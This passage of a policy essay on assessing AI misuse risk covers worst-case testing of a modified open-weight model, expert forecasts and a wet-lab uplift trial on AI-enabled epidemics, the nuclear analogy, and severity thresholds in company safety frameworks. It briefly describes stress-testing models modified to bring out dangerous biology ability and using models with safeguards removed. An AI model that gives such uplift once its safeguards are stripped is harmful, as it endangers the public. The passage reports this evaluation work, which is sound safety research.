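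Wallace and colleagues also asked how much releasing gpt-oss would add to the risk from models that people could already download. On most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss, so they judged the added risk to be small. They had not modified the rival models, so the comparison probably overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss, which is a sensible way to err in a worst-case study.

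This kind of testing has since become a standard recommendation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats it as necessary before any open-weight release and recommends that developers consider every way users could modify the model. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst-case behaviour of open-weight models. AISI's 2026 tests covered newer models, but AISI didn't try to bring out their full ability, so the results probably underestimate it slightly.

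### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Estimating risk from a model's test score requires judging how much a more capable model would help real attackers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

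The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, though most of the experts thought AI would not do so until after 2030. Taken literally, their forecasts would imply a risk of 1.5% once AI reached that level. The modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average across the SecureBio tests, which included a version of the same virology test, so an open-weight model may have been close to that level by August.

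A later experiment gives a reason to doubt this conclusion. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks and all the materials they needed for a series of laboratory tasks related to making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and one group could also use AI models from mid-2025, some without their usual safeguards. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI.

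Before the results came out, the median prediction of 77 forecasters was 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%, while superforecasters predicted 16% and 8%. The virologists' expertise apparently didn't help them judge how hard the work would be for beginners.

If the two groups were about equal in size, only four people succeeded with AI and five without. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. If the true success rate with AI were 10%, a group that size would still have about a one-in-ten chance of four or fewer successes. The models tested are also well over a year old. The trial is good evidence that models with high test scores did not make novices competent in mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about today's models.

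Among the 65 forecasters who answered again afterwards, the median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A major outbreak meant one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters thought the risk would be 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. But they expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030.

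These surveys, like the GovAI survey on computer worms, estimate how often a disaster might happen, not how large it could be, so an outbreak with 100,000 deaths counts the same as one with 100 million. A rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% doesn't change the worst case, but it adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year if each outbreak kills 100,000, and 84,000 if each kills seven million, as Covid-19 did.

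### Could one person with AI harm everyone?

Some people fear that AI will give any individual the power to harm all of humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues more carefully that AI removes earlier bottlenecks, so one motivated person might be able to do what used to take teams of experts and a lot of resources.

Others argue that physical obstacles will keep the danger close to its present level. For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year asking specialists how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. They concluded that AI was producing gradual change and not yet a revolution. An attacker still has to obtain the materials, produce the weapon and deliver it, and most people who are able to do this don't want to.

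Bajema and Zarka have the stronger case on nuclear weapons, because a model can't supply fissile material. Even with expert help, a lone chemical attacker would also have to obtain and handle enough material.

Physical obstacles may stop most people from starting an epidemic with a contagious agent, but they do little to limit the size of the outbreak. If AI helped one more person past these obstacles, the harm could be as great as if a government had released the same virus. Bajema and Zarka set aside speculative scenarios to help officials set priorities, so their findings are more useful for a best estimate than for a worst case.

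A cyberattack may face no physical obstacle, since attackers can rent computing power and the targets are already online. It could cause very large financial losses, but nobody has described how a worm could kill everyone.

The claim that one person could harm all of humanity therefore does not meet the test for a worst credible case. AI would have to help with every missing step, including reaching people in isolated places, and the RAND study could neither establish nor rule out that even a capable attacker would succeed at that. The opposite claim, that harm would stay at "today's level", does not hold as a general rule because that level already includes millions of deaths from a contagious virus. Physical bottlenecks can keep such attacks rare, but a successful one could still do great harm.

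### The nuclear analogy

Politicians and AI company leaders often compare AI with nuclear weapons, and some have proposed similar institutions to control it. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) finds one important similarity, which is that both need inputs few countries have enough of. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced model needs specialised chips. The United States and China together control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

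For estimating harm, the differences between chips and fissile material matter more than the similarities. A bomb uses up its fissile material when it explodes, but a chip can run a model repeatedly. Training a leading model also takes far more computing power than running it. Controls on chips can therefore limit who builds the next model and how many copies someone can run at once, but not who keeps the weights of existing models.

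Inspectors can also look for enrichment to bomb grade, which a civilian power station doesn't need. AI has no equivalent dividing line, since a model that helps chemists develop medicines may also help someone make a poison. AI development is also spread across many private companies. Firms built 51 notable models in 2023, compared with two built by governments.

The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons holds best during training, when a government can count chips and data centres somewhat as it counts centrifuges. Once a model's weights are released, they resemble a published bomb design, and safety depends on whatever else an attack requires.

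The analogy is also misleading about the harm per item. An assessor can estimate how many people one 100-kiloton warhead could kill, but can't do the same for one copy of a model without specifying the attack. Copies that students use for homework add nothing to the total harm, even if there are a million of them.

### How companies define severe harm

Many AI companies have published **safety frameworks**, which explain how they will manage extreme risks. A complete statement of the risk a company will accept would give both an amount of harm and a probability, such as "no more than a one-in-100,000 chance per year of an incident that kills 1,000 people". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined 12 frameworks and found that none combined the two in this way.

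A few companies quantify severity alone. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set a lower casualty threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

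Other companies describe harms without giving numbers. Meta lists outcomes it wants to prevent, including widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. Definitions of "catastrophic" also vary widely. Under California's law, an incident with 51 casualties can qualify, while Grey and Segerie reserve the word for disasters that affect about 10% of the world's population, or 800 million people.

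If a company states a severity threshold without a probability, readers can't tell what it will do. Two companies could both promise to prevent attacks that kill thousands, and readers couldn't tell from their documents that one accepts a 1% yearly chance of such an attack while the other accepts one in a million.

Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores measure companies' written promises, not their actions, and they don't cover the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. The probabilities are also missing partly because nobody can yet calculate them well.

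### Proposals for intolerable-risk thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggest grading harms on a scale, such as up to 10 deaths, 11 to 100 deaths and so on, and combining each grade with its likelihood. They argue that companies should not set the limits alone, because a company's tolerance for risk may differ from the public's.

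Raman and colleagues also want a margin of safety, especially for open weights. For example, if human-expert ability would be dangerous, a developer might set the limit for an open-weight model halfway to that level. They also suggest that a rule could use the upper end of the uncertainty range instead of the average. In the Active Site trial, the average result showed no benefit from AI, but a benefit was still possible at the upper end of the range. Under this rule, the developer would need a larger trial before treating the model as safe.

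They strongly oppose judging an open-weight model only by what it adds to the models already available. Suppose a rule allows each new model to be 5% more dangerous than the last. After 15 releases, the newest is about twice as dangerous as the first, even though each release followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method and say developers should also consider the total risk.

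The Berkeley proposals are a useful guide to setting thresholds, but the main difficulty remains that two careful assessors could disagree about whether a model had crossed one. Under the recommended limit for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a model must not be "substantially more useful" than existing sources. Some of the other examples give "x%" instead of an actual number.

### When to use the worst case and when to use expected harm

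Expected harm is a better basis for a rule than worst-case harm when attacks are common enough to measure, victims can recover, and the developer can change its safeguards. If criminals use a hosted model for 10,000 frauds a year that cost $5,000 each, the expected loss is $50 million a year. The developer can tighten its safeguards, see whether losses fall, and compare the savings with the inconvenience to honest users. A worst-case rule would add little, because no single fraud is large.

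The worst case should count for more when a mistake would be permanent and the harm could be too large to recover from. A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, or the millions of deaths that an attack could cause. The probability of an attack is also often a guess, and the developer might not learn how wrong it was until after one happens.

But a rule can't rely on the worst case alone, because the worst case hardly differs between models. Any model that can answer virology questions gives at least slight help with an attack that could kill millions. So does a textbook, and a rule that banned everything with that worst case would ban textbooks too. Esvelt's argument against publishing lists of dangerous viruses avoids this problem because it concerns specific information that attackers don't already have.

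A workable rule can use the worst case to decide which abilities to test and how strong the evidence of safety must be. It can then use uplift to decide whether a model passes. The standard should be higher for releasing weights than for offering hosted access. Raman and colleagues suggest that it could also be higher for biology than for cybersecurity, because software companies can usually distribute a patch much faster than governments can build physical defences. A model that fails the test for open release might still pass the test for hosted access, and its developer could publish the weights later if defences improved.
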